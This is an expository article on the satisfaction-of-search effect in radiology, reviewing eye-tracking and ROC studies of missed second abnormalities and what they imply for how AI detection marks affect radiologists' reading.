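# Satisfaction of search in radiology and what it predicts about AI marks

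## How radiologists search an image, and the question AI marks raise

Satisfaction of search means that a radiologist is less likely to detect an abnormality in a medical image when another is present or they have already found one. Radiologists described the effect in the 1960s and named it for their guess at the cause, which was that a reader who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. Later evidence put that guess in doubt, and cognitive scientists now prefer the neutral term "subsequent search miss" for missing a second target after finding a first (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021, *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*). Radiologists today often read images that detection software has already marked. A newer, separate question is whether these marks affect the reader in the way that finding an abnormality does.

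In a hypothetical case, AI software has put a box around a round white nodule, two centimetres across, in the upper right lung on a chest X-ray. The radiologist looks at the box, agrees, and dictates a sentence about the nodule. A fainter lesion lower down, partly behind the heart, has no box, and the radiologist's report does not mention it. A colleague who reopens the image a year later, knowing where to look, sees the lesion at once.

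A radiologist may see a nodule that AI has boxed but miss a second, unboxed lesion behind the heart. The radiologist may never have looked there, or may have looked and mistaken the lesion for a blood vessel. Finding the nodule may have caused the miss, and might have done so even without the box. Or the radiologist may have reasonably assumed that software able to find one lesion would have boxed the other too. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a record of where the radiologist looked and a way to distinguish poor detection from caution about reporting.

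### Gaze and coverage

The eyes cross an X-ray in jumps. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) defines a fixation as a pause of gaze at one place for a minimum time of around a tenth of a second, and a saccade as the movement from one fixation to the next. People make about four saccades a second and afterwards have little idea where they looked, according to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019). Researchers therefore use an eye tracker instead of asking radiologists where they looked. The tracker shines infrared light on the eye and works out the direction of gaze from the reflection on the cornea and the position of the pupil.

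Around each fixation is a region in which the reader can do the task without moving the eyes, the useful field of view. Sharpness falls off away from the centre of gaze, neighbouring shapes interfere with one another, and attention can handle only so much at once. The region also changes with the task: it is wider for a large mass than for a faint nodule. Wu and Wolfe cite one estimate that put the most effective radius for faint lung nodules at 3.5 degrees of visual angle, and another experiment in which detection had fallen by half at 5 degrees. (On a screen 60 centimetres away, one degree is about a centimetre.)

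Researchers use the fixations to compute coverage, the share of the image that falls within a chosen distance of the points where the gaze rested. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a mammography study, uses a radius of 2.5 degrees, which makes a circle 5 degrees across. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, a study of chest CT (computed tomography, which produces a stack of cross-sectional slices), notes that 5 degrees is the customary width for flat images but uses a circle 2.5 degrees across, on the grounds that complex images shrink the useful field of view and that novices may take in less at a glance. Halving the width cuts the area of each circle to a quarter. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* compares two lung CT studies with average coverage of 69% and 26.7%, and suggests that the difference may come from the assumed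 size of central vision.

A coverage figure on its own therefore means little. Wu and Wolfe put more trust in comparing how much of the image a reader covers in two conditions, using the same circle for both. Even then, lower coverage need not be bad. Someone looking for a pepper grinder does not search the kitchen floor, and radiologists look at less of the image as they gain experience because they learn where lesions do not occur. If readers cover less of a mammogram when the software is on, that is a concern only if they also miss more lesions.

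### Search, recognition and decision errors

Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine, who were among the first to track radiologists' eyes, classified missed lung nodules by whether and how long the reader had looked at them. In a search error, the reader never looks at the lesion. In a recognition error, the reader looks at the lesion but moves on too soon to recognise it. In a decision error, the reader keeps looking at the lesion, or keeps coming back to it, but still does not report it. Dwell time, the total time the gaze rests on a region, separates recognition errors from decision errors. Brunyé and colleagues report that the original rule required the gaze to come within 2.8 degrees of the nodule to count as a look, and set the dividing line between the two errors at 600 milliseconds.

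By that rule, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. The task was a plain search for lung nodules, without software. Radiologists evidently look at many of the lesions they miss in ordinary reading, so looking at a lesion and still missing it doesn't prove satisfaction of search. The useful comparison is between misses of the same lesion with and without another abnormality in the image.

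The split between recognition and decision errors is less clear than the percentages make it look. Manning, Ethell and Donovan's *Detection or decision errors?* (2004) also studied lung nodules on chest X-rays but set the boundary at about one second. Missing a nodule after looking at it for 800 milliseconds is therefore a decision error for Kundel and Nodine but a recognition error for Manning and colleagues. Adamo and colleagues object to any single cut-off because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. A long dwell suggests that something about the spot held the reader's attention, but an eye tracker cannot show that the reader considered a lesion and rejected it. In inattentional blindness, people attending to one task fail to notice a visible but unexpected object, sometimes even while looking directly at it.

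The distinction between lesions the reader did and did not look at is more reliable, although it also depends on a chosen cutoff, in this case the distance from the gaze to the lesion. A reader whose gaze passed 3 degrees from a large mass may well have seen it, but the original rule would still classify the miss as a search error.

### ROC area and the decision threshold

Readers can also miss more lesions because they require more evidence before reporting an abnormality, even if their ability to see lesions has not changed. The amount of evidence a reader requires is called the decision threshold. A stricter threshold reduces both correct detections and false alarms.

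Suppose a reader rates ten X-rays from 0 to 100 for how likely each is to contain a lesion. The five with lesions get 90, 80, 60, 45 and 20. The five normal ones get 70, 40, 30, 15 and 10. If the reader reports everything above 50, the report includes three of the five lesions, a sensitivity of 60%, and one false alarm among the five normal images, a specificity of 80%. Moving the threshold gives a different pair of numbers. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all such pairs, with sensitivity on one axis and the false-alarm rate on the other, and the ROC area is the area under the curve.

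If every abnormal image is paired with every normal one, the ROC area is the fraction of pairs in which the abnormal image has the higher rating. Here that is 20 of 25 pairs, or 0.80. A reader who guessed would score about 0.5, and a perfect reader would score 1.

Now let the reader miss one more lesion. This can happen in two quite different ways:

| | Lesions reported | False alarms | ROC area |
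|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings, threshold at 50 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Same ratings, threshold raised to 75 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Threshold at 50, but one lesion's rating falls from 60 to 25 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.72 |

If the threshold rises to 75, the reader can still tell abnormal from normal as well as before but is more reluctant to report. If the rating falls to 25, the reader has become worse at telling them apart. The lesion is missed in both cases, but the explanations differ, and so would the remedies. A study that counts only misses cannot show which explanation is correct.

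The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of detection software, recommends an ROC measure as part of the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity alongside it. It recommends basing sensitivity and specificity on the reader's actual decision, such as whether to call the patient back, rather than on ratings made afterward.

### What a mark is and when it appears

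An AI mark is a box, circle or score that detection software places on an image. Older systems are called computer-aided detection, or CAD. Marks vary in size, outline, number and closeness to the lesion, and the FDA lists all four among the factors that may affect how well a clinician reads the image. Some current systems also score each suspicious region. The software in the mammography study mentioned above uses a scale from 1 to 100, where 100 is the highest likelihood of cancer.

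Software has its own threshold, and if the manufacturer lowers it, the software marks more lesions but also more harmless tissue. A lesion may go unmarked because it fell just short of that threshold or because the software was never built to find it. Many systems detect only one type of abnormality, so if a lung-nodule detector marks nothing, that is no evidence about whether a rib is broken. In companion guidance on applications to market such software, the FDA says that user training should cover known limitations, such as a system's inability to identify calcified nodules. In its model label warning, the FDA tells clinicians not to rely solely on the software's output and to systematically review the patient's images in full.

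The timing of the marks matters as much as their appearance. A concurrent display makes the marks available from the start of the reading, while a second-reader display shows them only after the radiologist has completed an unaided search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* discusses one variant, an interactive mode in which readers call up marks when they want them. In experiments on a second-reader system, researchers can record the reader's opinion just before and just after the marks appear. For a concurrent system, they need two separate readings of the same image, and the FDA recommends at least four weeks between them so that readers do not remember the case.

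### Two accounts of the unmarked miss

According to what may be called the found-lesion account, an AI mark affects readers in the same way as a lesion they find themselves. The mark makes them stop searching early or causes attentional narrowing, in which they search a smaller area or are ready to notice fewer kinds of finding.

According to the reliance account, readers miss abnormalities in unmarked areas because they take the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing is there. This is a case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, when it is wrong. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, call it over-reliance. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2026) advised radiologists, "Don't let AI silence override your search pattern."

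These accounts predict different results when the software marks nothing. Suppose an X-ray has one lesion that the software fails to mark, and comparable readers view it with the software off, with the software on but no marks, or with a mark elsewhere in the image. If the found-lesion account is right, misses should rise only when there is a mark elsewhere. If readers are relying on the absence of marks, misses should already rise when the software is on but marks nothing, and a mark elsewhere need not add to them. A study that compares only "software off" with "mark elsewhere" will find more misses under either account, so its results can't distinguish between them. Interpreting an experiment therefore requires knowing whether its images without marks were read with the software on or off.

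Gaze supplies further evidence, though I would not be needed to point out its limits if dwell times were less ambiguous.

Radiologists who miss a second lesion have often looked at it. If an AI mark affects them the way a found lesion does, they should also have looked at many of the unmarked lesions they miss. If they instead trust the software to find lesions, they have little reason to look at unmarked tissue, so search errors, in which they never look at the lesion, should be common. But reliance can also affect readers after they look. A reader may look at the shadow behind the heart, hesitate, see no box and dismiss it, and the eye-tracking data would then show a decision error. A look followed by a miss therefore does not rule out reliance. Extra misses in images without marks would be hard to explain by the found-lesion account, because those images have no mark to act as a found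 lesion.

Both accounts could be true, and a mark might also do harm by being conspicuous. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) start from the idea that a salient object can make people give up a search early even when it is irrelevant to the task. They test this using letters in place of lesions, comparing searches in which a red circle surrounds the wrong letter with searches that have no circle. Patterson and Kunar suggest that a mark drawn on a mammogram may also cover tissue the reader needs to see. They replace the mark with a message beside the image so that nothing covers the tissue, though readers still rely on the AI.

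### How a mark differs from a found lesion

When AI software marks a possible lesion, it may spare the reader some of the work of finding it, although the reader still has to judge whether the mark is right. If the work of finding a first lesion impairs the search for a second, a mark may therefore impair that search less. In a concurrent display, the mark may also appear before the search begins and can direct the first fixation, whereas an unaided reader always has to do some searching before finding a lesion.

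An AI mark may be false, such as a box around a harmless rib crossing. A reader who dismisses it has not found a lesion, so on a strict reading of the found-lesion account, the search should continue as before. False marks also help experimenters isolate the effect of the software. When a mark sits on one of two real lesions, that lesion could cause satisfaction of search by itself, so the fair comparison is with the same two lesions and no mark. A false mark on an image with a single lesion avoids this problem because no other lesion could cause the effect.

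Researchers can also switch an AI mark off, so the same image can serve in every condition. To study a real lesion, they have to insert or remove an abnormality.

The last difference is that the absence of a mark carries information. If software reads 10,000 screening images, 100 of them with cancer, and marks 90 of the cancers and a tenth of the normal images, it leaves 8,920 images unmarked, 10 of them with cancer. The chance of cancer in an unmarked image is then about 1 in 900, down from 1 in 100 overall, so a reader who searches unmarked images less hard is responding to a real difference in the odds. But the patients with those 10 cancers depend entirely on the reader to find them. Moher and colleagues acknowledge that participants in their study may have made the same inference, because in the conditions with circles, a display without a circle never contained a target.

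## Adding a nodule to a chest X-ray: measuring the second miss

The idea that radiologists miss a second abnormality because finding the first satisfies them came from W. J. Tuddenham, in a 1962 article on visual search and reader error, and from M. J. Smith, in the 1967 book *Error and Variation in Diagnostic Radiology*. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Satisfaction of search*: if the job is to tell abnormal images from normal ones, a single finding completes it. As a remedy, Tuddenham wanted radiologists to search the film in a fixed order, and suggested training them with an automatic scanning device. According to Adamo and colleagues, about 30 years passed before anyone tested the satisfaction explanation.

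Ordinary clinical cases can't test satisfaction of search, because the test needs the same lesion with and without a second abnormality, and each case provides only one of these.

### The same X-ray with and without the nodule

For *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues started with chest X-rays that contained a real lesion (the native abnormality) and made a second copy of each with a simulated lung nodule added. The nodule never overlapped the native abnormality, which was physically identical in the two copies. They chose nodules because these were among the few chest abnormalities that could be simulated convincingly.

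Suppose the native abnormality is a broken rib on the left and the added nodule is in the right lung. The experimenters score only the reader's response to the rib, so reporting the nodule alone counts as a miss. Overlooking the nodule doesn't affect the score. The set must also include X-rays with no native abnormality, because plotting an ROC curve requires false alarms as well as detections.

Comparing the same X-ray with and without the added nodule controls for image difficulty. A lesion partly hidden by the heart is equally hidden in both copies, so a drop in detection must come from the nodule. Comparing X-rays from patients who have one lesion with X-rays from patients who have two lacks this control, because the second group may be sicker, older or harder to image.

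Readers were less accurate on the native abnormalities when the nodule was present. Averaged over the individual readers, the drop in ROC area had a p-value of 0.025, meaning that a drop at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 40 if nodules made no difference. When Berbaum and colleagues pooled all the readers into a single curve, the drop had a p-value of 0.080, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, although the p-value for a second measure of accuracy was just below it (0.047). These results alone are only decent evidence, and the case for the effect rests on the same group finding it again in 1991 and 2000.

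The design ignores the order in which readers find the lesions. Adamo and colleagues point out that every theory of the effect is about what happens after the first find, while the experimenters scored the native abnormality regardless of which lesion the reader found first. If a reader spots the broken rib before the nodule, finding the nodule cannot have affected whether they found the rib, so such readings dilute any effect of finding the nodule. But a conspicuous nodule might also draw the reader's eye and cause a miss even if the reader never identifies it as a nodule. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a second lesion being present, and we have to infer the effect of finding it. This limitation matters less for AI marks, because a box on the screen is also present whether or not the reader accepts it.

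The same group later reused the paired images and the study design with eye trackers, and again with computer marks on the added nodule.

### How long readers kept looking

If Tuddenham and Smith were right, readers should finish sooner when an X-ray has an added nodule. *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1991) timed ten readers on the paired X-rays. A typical inspection lasted 46 seconds. On average, readers found the added nodule at 18 seconds and the native abnormality at 25, and reported false positives at 33.

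Detection fell as before, but nothing in the timing looked like an early exit. The readers spent the same total time on images with no lesion, one lesion or two. Those who found the native abnormality took no longer to do so when the nodule was there. And after the average nodule at 18 seconds, a typical inspection still had 28 seconds to run. (The measurement had a cost of its own: interrupting the search to record times also made the readers less accurate.)

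Many researchers took this as the end of the satisfaction theory. The review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* credits Berbaum's group with showing that the idea that radiologists stop searching early is wrong, and notes that the name has stuck anyway. Berbaum and colleagues were more careful in 1991, when they linked the effect partly to "perceptual capture" and partly to a strategic decision to stop searching.

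Their caution was justified, because total time is the wrong thing to compare. It includes the time a reader spends examining a nodule, deciding what it is and perhaps reporting it. If that takes eight seconds and the inspection still lasts 46, the reader has spent eight seconds less on the rest of the image. Hollingworth and colleagues make this objection, and their own experiment shows how thoroughly equal totals can hide the difference.

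Hollingworth and colleagues asked 60 untrained volunteers to look for "ghosts", semi-transparent faces blended into photographs of forest and jungle. Each scene held no face, one or two. Much as in the added-nodule design, each faint face appeared alone for some volunteers and with a more visible face for others. Volunteers found 58.3% of the faint faces when they were alone and 48.1% when the other face was there. When volunteers missed the faint face, they spent an average of 16.9 seconds on the scene, whether it was the only face or they had found the other one. The 1991 measure would therefore show no early stopping. But volunteers who had found the other face spent about four of those seconds reporting it. Excluding reporting time, volunteers searched for 12.8 seconds when they had found the other face and 16.5 seconds when the faint face was the only one.

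They also ran a shorter version with 18 radiologists at a congress in Vienna. The radiologists found 68.5% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 50.0% of those that appeared with a visible face. In this version, even the total time was shorter after they found a face (21.2 seconds versus 31.9). Volunteers who quit sooner after finding a visible face tended to show a larger effect, though the correlation was modest (−0.32).

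I wouldn't carry these numbers over to a reading room.

The experiment used forest scenes instead of chest X-rays and included only 18 radiologists. Everyone was also told to average no more than 30 seconds a scene, which gave them a reason to move on. In 1995, Samuel and colleagues gave radiologists up to 30 seconds per chest X-ray and also found that they spent less time on images with two abnormalities. But Adamo and colleagues note that those readers ran out of time on more than 80% of trials. Still, the forest experiment shows that the 1991 timings never ruled out a shortened search.

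Chest CT shows more clearly where readers spend their time, because they scroll through a stack of slices and the experimenter can time each part of the stack. Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues applied the added-nodule method to CT in 2013. According to Hollingworth and colleagues, readers spent on average 9 seconds longer on the slices that held the added nodule than on the same slices without it, and 12 seconds less on all the other slices. Total reading time did not differ significantly. Most of these readers were residents and fellows, so experienced radiologists may divide their time differently.

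So the simple version of the theory, that readers stop searching once they see the nodule, is wrong. A milder version, that they keep searching but search the rest of the image less than they otherwise would, fits the CT timings and is compatible with the X-ray ones. The same problem arises in timing radiologists who use AI. Judging a box drawn by the AI also takes time, so even if the total reading time is unchanged, they may have spent less of it searching the unmarked tissue.

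### From lost accuracy to a stricter threshold

The early experiments used film. Twenty-five years after the first of them, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) repeated the test with digital images in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*. Twenty radiologists each read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. About half the X-rays had a native abnormality. These varied and included broken ribs, air leaking around a lung, hernias, gallstones, and a neck mass pushing the windpipe aside.

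This time the nodule made no difference to accuracy (p = 0.93). At a 10% false-alarm rate, readers detected about 33% of the native abnormalities with or without it. But when the nodule was present, they still reported fewer native abnormalities and made fewer false alarms, because they had become more reluctant to report anything else.

Berbaum's group calls these two patterns Type I and Type II effects. In a Type I effect, the reader detects fewer abnormalities but makes as many false alarms as before, so the ROC curve drops. In a Type II effect, the reader also makes fewer false alarms, which amounts to applying a stricter decision threshold, and the ROC curve may be unchanged.

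The original analysis compared ROC curves. Because ROC area does not change when a reader only becomes stricter, a change of threshold went unnoticed for decades. When Berbaum and colleagues reanalysed the experiments of 1990 and 2000 with newer methods, they found both a loss of accuracy and a stricter threshold. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, then ran the digital version of the experiment on 20 radiologists at or near the end of a working day, and again found the stricter threshold.

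Readers in these experiments rated their confidence, so each has several thresholds, from strict to lenient. The table gives the midpoint of that range.

| | Native abnormalities reported, without → with nodule | False alarms, without → with nodule |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 and 2000, film, reanalysed | 52.0% → 45.4% | 18.5% → 15.0% |
| 2015, digital | 34.6% → 29.0% | 11.5% → 7.5% |
| 2017, digital, tired readers | 39% → 33% | 10% → 5% |

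Detections fell by 6 or 7 percentage points in every row, but the drop in false alarms varied. False alarms fell by about a fifth in the film experiments, by a third in 2015, and by half among the tired readers.

The film readers were already more reluctant to report other abnormalities when there was a nodule, and only their additional loss of accuracy later disappeared. Radiologists had for years described these misses as failures to see the second lesion, but some were failures to report it. Adamo and colleagues therefore simplify this history a little when they describe it as a move from mainly Type I errors to Type II.

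Nobody knows why the accuracy loss went away. Berbaum and colleagues suggest changes in education and practice as an explanation. Over those decades, digital screens replaced film, and CT took over many of the difficult cases. The readers were also different people, and the lower detection rates in the table suggest that the digital cases were harder. With so many differences, the comparison across decades can't single out a cause.

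"Reluctance" here may mean that a radiologist with a definite nodule to report sees less point in adding a doubtful shadow. Berbaum and colleagues favour a similar explanation. The added nodule did not change inspection time in 2015 (p = 0.58), so they conclude that reduced search was not responsible. But they again measured total time, which has the same flaw as in 1991. A shorter search could also look just like reluctance. False positives in the 1991 experiment came late, at 33 seconds on average, so a reader who stops a little sooner would lose some false alarms as well as some real lesions. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, even treat the threshold in a visual search as a quitting point, the moment when the searcher stops whether or not the target has been found. Ratings and total times can't distinguish a radiologist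 who saw the shadow and decided not to report it from one who never looked at it, though gaze recordings might.

The Type II pattern also limits what AI studies can show. If a mark acts like an added nodule, readers should report fewer lesions and fewer false alarms in the unmarked parts of the image. But readers who trust the software to have marked everything would do the same. A fall in both suggests that the marks have changed readers' behaviour, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

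### Why counts from the clinic look so much worse

A loss of 6 or 7 points is much smaller than the figures often cited in the clinical literature. The best known come from bone X-rays. In 2000, Ashman, Yu and Wolfman tested readers on cases with several findings. *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) reports that the readers detected about 78% of first findings but only around 40% of second and third ones. Having already found something does not necessarily account for the whole 38-point difference.

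Some of the gap in detection rates between first and second findings, perhaps most of it, could exist without satisfaction of search. Suppose every patient has one obvious fracture, which readers detect 80% of the time, and one hairline fracture, which they detect 40% of the time, and neither affects detection of the other. If the obvious fracture is counted as the first finding and the hairline fracture as the second, the detection rates are 80% and 40%, very close to Ashman's result.

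Detection can appear to drop from the first finding to the second even when both are equally hard to see. Suppose an X-ray shows two fractures, each with a 60% chance of detection whether or not the reader finds the other, and "first" means whichever one the reader finds first. Out of 100 readers, 84 will find at least one fracture and 36 will find both. Someone tabulating first and second findings would record 84% and 36%, a 48-point drop produced entirely by the way of counting. Becker and colleagues describe a related problem in laboratory searches, where researchers who count only targets found second exclude the easy cases in which the reader found that target first. Psychologists now correct for this statistically. In Ashman's case, the missing comparison is how often readers detect the same second and third findings when each is the only one present.

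Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues did make that comparison for bones in *Missed fractures resulting from satisfaction of search effect*. They assembled 46 cases in which one X-ray of a patient's series showed a subtle fracture. In one condition the rest of the series was free of fractures, and in the other they swapped in an X-ray with an additional fracture. Readers were significantly less accurate on the subtle fracture in the cases where they had reported the additional one. The additional fracture was on a separate film, so it can't have cluttered the view of the subtle one. Because readers had actually reported it, this experiment also came closer than the chest studies to testing the effect of a find. So the effect in bones is real, whatever its size, but it doesn't always occur. In a later experiment by the same group, major injuries on the first films did not lower accuracy for subtle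 fractures on the films that followed.

Audits of reading errors have a different weakness, which is that they can't show whether finding one abnormality caused the reader to miss another. Taylor draws on a children's hospital that reviewed more than 477,000 cases from 2003 on and found 11,346 discrepancies (2.4%) between the report and what the images and the patient's later course showed. In one example, a seven-year-old had fallen on an elbow, and the radiologist found two subtle fractures but missed a dislocation of the head of the radius, one of the forearm bones. Taylor presents this as a satisfaction-of-search error, and it may well be one. But some readers would have missed the same dislocation in an elbow with no fractures, and the audit has no such elbow for comparison.

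The same goes for the claim that second misses account for up to a third of certain reading errors, which Adamo and colleagues cite from an audit of neck X-rays after injury. A badly injured patient has more lesions, so a reader can miss more after finding the first. The share of errors that follow a find will be high in such patients even if finding one lesion doesn't affect the search for the next.

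Sometimes the reader also has a good reason to stop. Sharma, Kota and colleagues (2022), in *Satisfaction of search (SOS) error and new lesions identification on imaging*, reviewed the readings of 1,655 patients in four cancer trials. Radiologists often did not mark further new lesions once they had established that a patient's disease was progressing. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to satisfaction of search. But progression is usually the outcome such a trial is designed to measure, so a radiologist who had established it may have seen the other lesions and had no need to record them.

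## Tracking the eyes: was the second abnormality looked at?

Between 1995 and 2001, researchers recorded radiologists' gaze to find out whether the radiologists had looked at the second abnormality they missed. They usually had on chest X-rays, but mostly had not on abdominal X-rays taken with contrast material, which turns part of the image bright white.

### Looked at and still missed

Samuel and colleagues (1995), in *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, tracked the eyes of eight radiologists reading chest images with simulated lung nodules and native abnormalities. Readers detected nodules less well on images that also had a native abnormality (p < 0.005), but nodules did not make them worse at detecting native abnormalities. Berbaum's group had found the opposite in 1990, when nodules lowered the detection of native abnormalities. Samuel and colleagues' explanation is that an obvious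 abnormality captures attention, so a subtle one elsewhere goes undetected. If so, AI marks could lead readers to miss unmarked lesions, because a box makes whatever it surrounds obvious.

According to Adamo and colleagues, the readers had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed. They looked at missed nodules for a prolonged time only when the image had no native abnormality; otherwise they tended to glance at the nodule and move on, which counts as a recognition error. Adamo and colleagues report a 20% increase in recognition errors but don't say whether they mean percentage points.

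Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine, who worked with Samuel, returned to the question with Toto in *Eye-position study of the effects of a verbal prompt and pictorial backgrounds* (1999). They conclude that prominent native abnormalities don't change how readers search but compete with the nodule at the moment of recognition. Telling readers to look for nodules did change their search, and they looked early at the places where nodules are most likely. They also accepted weaker evidence, so they reported more real nodules and more false ones, but their ability to tell the two apart did not change.

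Berbaum's group tested the role of gaze with its own added-nodule design. For *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1998), 20 radiologists read ten chest X-rays, nine of them with a native abnormality, each with and without a nodule. Readers again detected fewer native abnormalities when the nodule was there. But they had looked at the ones they missed for just as long: 7.80 seconds with the nodule and 7.45 without. In another comparison, readers spent 9.4 seconds on native abnormalities they missed in images with a nodule, and 9.5 seconds on those they detected in images without one. (The two comparisons must use different sets of readings, since they give different averages for abnormalities missed when a nodule was present.)

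If readers had never looked at the extra lesions they missed when the nodule was present, their average gaze time on missed lesions would have fallen. Suppose they missed 40 lesions without the nodule, looking at each for an average of 7.45 seconds, and 50 with it, and never looked at the ten extra ones. The average with the nodule would then be about 6 seconds. The measured average rose slightly instead. With only ten X-rays, the experiment can't rule out a few search errors, but they can't explain most of the effect.

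Wu and Wolfe report that in Berbaum's chest study, 35% of errors were recognition errors, 58% were decision errors and very few were search errors. The readers had looked at most of the abnormalities they missed, so a study of AI marks that measured only coverage would not detect errors like these.

### What a 30-second limit does to the evidence

Samuel's readers reached the 30-second limit on more than 80% of trials, which weakens the finding that they searched images with two abnormalities for less time. All of those trials have the same recorded search time, so any difference must come from the minority that ended early, and those may be unusual, with easier images or faster readers. The limit could also hide early stopping. A reader who would have spent 60 seconds on an image with one abnormality and 40 on an image with two would have a recorded time of 30 seconds for both.

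A fixed time limit also means that every second spent on an obvious abnormality leaves less time for the rest of the image. Without a limit, a radiologist can examine the abnormality and still spend the usual time on everything else. Samuel's readers mostly couldn't, so the limit may partly explain why they looked more briefly at the nodules they missed.

The time limit can even change the category of an error. Suppose a reader's gaze passes over a faint nodule for 200 milliseconds every seven and a half seconds. Over 30 seconds, the nodule gets four glances, or 800 milliseconds of dwell time, so missing it counts as a decision error under the usual 600-millisecond rule. If an obvious abnormality takes up 15 of those seconds, the nodule gets only two glances, or 400 milliseconds, and the same miss counts as a recognition error. Yet the glances are no shorter than before, and the reader never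 considers the nodule in either case. Some of Samuel's additional recognition errors could have arisen this way.

### Recognition or decision?

Dwell time adds up over the whole inspection, so the longer a reader searches, the more likely several uninformative glances are to be classed together as a decision error. This may also help explain why Samuel's group attributed misses to recognition, while most of the misses in Berbaum's chest study were decision errors.

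Dwell time also depends on the size of the region researchers draw around the lesion. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung cancer detection, reports a typical radius of 1 degree and dwell times on chest X-rays of 0.32 to 3.80 seconds. The averages in Berbaum's chest study are about twice the top of that range. A circle with a radius of 2.8 degrees, the distance in Kundel and Nodine's original rule, has nearly eight times the area of a 1-degree circle and will count more gaze from the same eye movements, including some directed at neighbouring ribs and vessels.

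The review adds that researchers generally take a longer dwell to mean that the viewer is less confident. That is plausible, but a viewer can be unsure about a spot without having recognised a possible lesion there and rejected it.

Berbaum's group tried to distinguish failures of recognition from failures of decision by having readers talk as they read. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2000), 20 readers each read 58 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half the X-rays had a native abnormality. The readers said aloud which features and regions they were considering, and separately stated what they would include in a report. A reader who mentions a shadow behind the heart but leaves it out of the report has made a decision about it. If the reader never mentions it, recognition has probably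 failed.

On this evidence, the misses caused by the nodule were mainly recognition errors. Adamo and colleagues note that decision errors made up a smaller share of misses than they do when researchers use a single dwell-time cut-off.

But talking also made the readers better at the task. When Berbaum and colleagues set aside what readers reported about the nodule itself, the ROC area was no lower with the nodule than without it. They still found a smaller effect when they looked only at native abnormalities that readers missed in one condition and found in the other. Describing what they were looking at may have made the readers more deliberate and systematic. *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (2006) suggests more specifically that each reader built an informal checklist to have something to say.

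This protection makes the shift from decision to recognition errors hard to interpret. Classifying errors by dwell time may have mislabelled recognition errors as decision errors all along. Or speaking may have prevented the decision errors. A radiologist who has just said aloud that there is a shadow behind the heart may find it harder to leave that shadow out of the report, and then most of the remaining misses would be recognition errors. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because it changed the readers' behaviour and the method of classification at the same time.

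Speech is also a biased record, because a radiologist who moves their eyes four times a second can't describe every shadow they consider. If they dismiss a lesion in half a second without mentioning it, the miss will look like a failure of recognition. Speech alone also can't show whether they ever looked at a lesion they didn't mention.

Wu and Wolfe cite an experiment by Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski in which radiologists benefited from being shown the places they had looked at for a long time without reporting anything. This suggests that at least some long dwells fall on lesions that a reader can recognise on a second look. It doesn't show that the reader consciously rejected those lesions the first time.

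So dwell time is good evidence that a reader's eyes reached a lesion and stayed there, but it gives little evidence of how the reader interpreted it. A better test would combine gaze with a separate record of the reader's thinking. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* (van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues, 2016) recommends this kind of check, but found that most of the 22 eye-tracking papers it reviewed had compared gaze only with performance.

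The uncertainty also affects how to read the stricter threshold that Berbaum and colleagues found in 2015. The earlier chest study only weakly supports the idea that the 2015 readers saw the second lesion and chose not to report it. Its figure of 58% for decision errors seems to fit, since readers who did this would make many such errors. But that figure depends on the doubtful boundary, and the study used different readers and images 17 years earlier.

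### Fractures: a shorter search that still reached the lesion

A radiologist can also search for less time and still look at the lesion. Berbaum and colleagues (2001) showed this in *Gaze dwell times on acute trauma injuries missed*, using patients who appeared to have several injuries. As in their 1994 experiment on missed fractures, they gave readers a series of X-rays for each simulated patient. The first film sometimes had a fracture. A later film had a subtle fracture, and another was normal.

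Ten radiologists read ten such cases in each of two experiments. In one experiment, the first film showed minor limb fractures with the bone still in line, and these had no measurable effect on detection of the subtle fracture. In the other, the first film showed more serious injuries, and readers missed the subtle fracture more often.

A fracture on the first film also made readers search the later films for less time, which seems to fit the original satisfaction theory. The gaze data did not support the theory, however, because readers' eyes had reached the subtle fractures they missed. Berbaum and colleagues therefore ruled out faulty scanning as the cause of the misses.

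Berbaum and colleagues suggested that the more severe the first fracture, the worse readers would do on the others. But in Berbaum's later *Satisfaction of search for subtle skeletal fractures*, major injuries had no such effect, and neither did major injuries shown on CT. The 2001 effect came from only ten cases, so it may have depended on something particular to them. Adamo and colleagues write that when the first abnormality is clinically very important, the resulting misses can all be errors of recognition and decision, but for fractures the evidence for this comes from the same ten cases.

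### Contrast material and the rest of the abdomen

Contrast material such as barium blocks X-rays, so an organ filled with it stands out white against grey surroundings. Doctors use it to examine organs that barely show on a plain film, which is an X-ray taken without contrast. Other abnormalities, such as a calcified gallstone, can show up on a plain film and should still be visible on the contrast film wherever the contrast does not cover them, but radiologists report them less often on contrast films than on plain films.

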